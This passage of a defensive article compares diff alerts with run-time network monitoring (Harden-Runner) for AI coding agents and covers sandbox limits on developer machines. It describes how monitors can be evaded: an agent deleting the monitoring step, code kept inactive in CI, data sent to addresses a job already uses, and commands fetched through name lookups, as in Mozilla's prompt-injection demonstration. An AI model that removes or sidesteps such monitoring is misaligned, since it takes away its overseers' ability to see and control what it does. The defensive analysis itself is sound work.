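The monitor's own settings need protection too. On GitHub's standard runners, Harden-Runner is a step in the workflow file, so a coding agent that can edit the file can delete the step. An alert on build script changes would fire on that edit. StepSecurity also lets teams store the list of approved addresses outside the repository.

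### One new call, checked both ways

Suppose a coding agent working on the web shop adds a function that checks customers' delivery addresses with an outside service. The function sends a web request to a server the project has never contacted.

A diff alert can fire as soon as the pull request opens, before the code runs. It shows the reviewer the file and line but may not show the server's address, because the code could read that from a setting or build it at run time.

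Harden-Runner records the real address, the program that contacted it and the time, even if the request came from deep inside a dependency. But it can do so only if a CI job runs the new function. Developers often replace outside services with stand-ins in tests, so that the tests are fast and don't fail when a service is down. The function could then pass every test without contacting the server, and the first real request would come from the live shop, where Harden-Runner isn't running.

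The methods fail in different situations:

| Situation | Diff alert | Run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The address is in a setting outside the repository | Reports the call but not the address | Reports the address |
| A dependency makes the call | Reports it only if the tool examines the dependency | Reports it |
| No CI job runs the code | Reports the call | Misses it |
| The code stays inactive in CI | Reports the call | Misses it |
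| The code fetches a harmful command later | Reports at most the fetch | Reports new addresses that the command contacts |
| A moved tag changes an action's code | Misses it | Reports new addresses that the action contacts |
| The code sends data to an address the job already uses | Reports the new call | Misses it |

The biggest limitation of a run-time tool is that it cannot detect code that never runs. GoLeash could not catch attacks planted in code that never ran, and the myNetwork payload included a check meant to keep it inactive in CI.

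The tj-actions attack is the best example of the opposite case, since it left the affected projects' files unchanged but contacted a new address. A baseline of addresses would have missed the related attack on reviewdog, which needed no network call. Harden-Runner can now also detect programs that read the memory of the runner's main process, as the reviewdog attack did, but only on Linux.

The two results are more useful together. StepSecurity's *Investigating Anomalous Outbound Network Calls* advises investigators to check whether the new address appears in the commit. If it does, as it might for the delivery service, the reviewer can read the surrounding code and judge whether the call belongs. If the address appears nowhere in the project, the call may have come from a dependency, an action or text that the code fetched while running. A tool could automate this check and put addresses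 that are missing from the project at the top of the reviewer's list. Many would still be harmless, because an updated dependency may have a good reason to contact a new server.

### Limits on the agent's own machine

Harden-Runner would not have protected the developer in Mozilla's demonstration, because Claude Code was running on the developer's computer, not a CI runner. On a developer's computer, the most useful protection is limiting what the agent's commands can reach.

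When OpenAI's Codex runs on the company's servers, it has internet access while it sets up a project but, by default, none afterwards. GitLab runs its agents in a sandbox that restricts access to the network and files. Anthropic lets its own coding agents contact only approved addresses. These limits apply even when no one recognises the code as malicious. In Mozilla's demonstration, a machine without internet access could not have fetched the harmful command, or connected to the attacker's server if the command had arrived some other way. The limits also take effect before the code runs, whereas an alert can come too late, as BewAIre's did for hackerbot-claw's first pull request.

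A limit on internet access leaves the setup stage exposed, because Codex needs the internet then to install dependencies. A malicious install script could run during setup and send out any secrets on the machine. A team should therefore install only packages that a scanner has already checked, and keep valuable secrets off the machine at every stage. A sandbox that hides the developer's files and passwords also helps, because it leaves little for a malicious command to steal.

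As in Harden-Runner's block mode, secrets can still leak through approved addresses. An agent that can write to GitHub can post secrets there, so read-only access is safer when the agent does not need to publish anything. Name lookups also need a limit, because some network controls block connections but still allow lookups, and Mozilla's demonstration fetched its command through a lookup.

Settings can also be wrong, as in the Anthropic test that ran on the real internet by mistake. To catch this, a team can have the sandbox try to reach a forbidden address at the start of each session and start the agent only if the attempt fails.

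A sandbox prevents the code from doing damage while the agent works, which gives a reviewer time to act on the diff alert before the merge. It doesn't protect the people who later use the code. An agent without internet access can still write a program that downloads malware, and the download will work once somebody merges the change and runs the program on a computer with internet access.
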